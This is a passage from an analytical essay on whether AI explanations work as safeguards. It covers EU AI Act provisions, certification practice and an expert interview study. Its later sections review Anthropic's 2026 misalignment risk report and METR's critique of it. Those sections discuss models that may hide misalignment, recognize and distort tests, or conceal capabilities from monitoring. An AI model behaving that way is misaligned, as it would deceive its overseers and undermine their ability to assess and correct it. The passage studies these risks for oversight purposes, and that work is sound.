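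The new law does not list Article 86 among the rules it postpones, so the Act's general starting date of August 2, 2026 should apply. But the right exists only for high-risk systems, and the rules that define this category start in December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

Systems already on the market when the rules start have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A hospital's new scanners would presumably not count as a change in the design of its X-ray model, even if they made the model much less reliable.

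Meeting these requirements would not show that an explanation works as a safeguard. None of the three articles requires a test of faithfulness or evidence that people catch more errors with an explanation than without it. Article 14 gives overseers a task that clinicians did badly in the trial with biased models. An applicant who receives an explanation under Article 86 may be able to challenge an obvious mistake, such as a wrong income figure, but one decision reveals little about how the system treats everyone else. Other parts of the Act may do more to address problems that appear in use, because they require developers to monitor their systems after release and report serious incidents.

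### What certification asks for

In certification, an independent body checks whether a product meets a standard. For ordinary electronic systems with a safety function, engineers identify the situations that could injure or kill someone and assess the risk of each. They then guard against systematic errors, such as design mistakes, and show that the probability of random failures stays below a set limit. A shortcut learned by a model resembles a design mistake more than a random failure, since the model makes the same error whenever the same conditions occur. But a certifier cannot find the shortcut in the design documents, because nobody wrote it down.

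Explanations might fill that gap. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, recommends analyzing machine learning software to show that its decisions rest on relevant data and not on artifacts. According to Fresz and colleagues, developers can use this analysis as a pass-or-fail test. A failure is informative if someone confirms the suspected artifact. Relying on a pass means inferring that a model is sound because its explanation shows no artifacts, and the evidence for that inference is much weaker.

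In early 2024, Fresz and colleagues asked 15 experts in AI and certification how useful explanations are. The experts saw high potential for checking whether a model is plausible, finding biases and errors, and understanding the data, but little for assuring that a system is safe. Fresz and colleagues say this is because certification relies on complete and correct information about a system, while explanations are often incomplete and sometimes wrong. In practice, developers often chose methods because they were easy to use, and SHAP was popular even though the experts were skeptical of its reliability.

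The sample was small, and the researchers found the experts through their own contacts. All of the experts came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. The interviews also predate natural language autoencoders and the other recent tools for language models. But the distinction between finding faults and giving assurance is consistent with the experiments on both older and newer tools.

### What one low-risk judgment rested on

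Developers of the most capable language models publish their own risk assessments. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document. This is the risk that Anthropic's models cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims that nobody intended.

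Anthropic's argument consists of eight claims. One is that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behavior generally and that nobody has noticed. Four lines of evidence support this claim:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models makes such misalignment unlikely.
- Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial makes it somewhat unlikely.
- The way Anthropic trained these particular models makes it somewhat unlikely.
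- The results of the alignment assessment make it unlikely.

Readings of a model's internals would belong to the last of these, so even a perfect tool would supply only part of the argument. The conclusion, "very unlikely", is stronger than any of the four judgments. As with the engineer's two checks, this is reasonable only if the four would not all be wrong for the same reason. A model that recognized tests could distort the alignment assessment, and if earlier models also recognized tests, experience with them would be misleading too. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

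Anthropic makes a weaker claim about severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It argues that the expected harm is low and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. This type of fault is the hardest to rule out from a sample of ordinary behavior, and Anthropic acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's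 methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not examine the models themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

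A low risk rating that depends on a model's limited capabilities holds only while those capabilities stay limited. An inspection that established what a model is trying to do might remain useful as its successors became more capable, but the reviewers did not think Anthropic had evidence that strong. Anthropic warns that its models may have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, and that capabilities and behavior might change suddenly as models grow.
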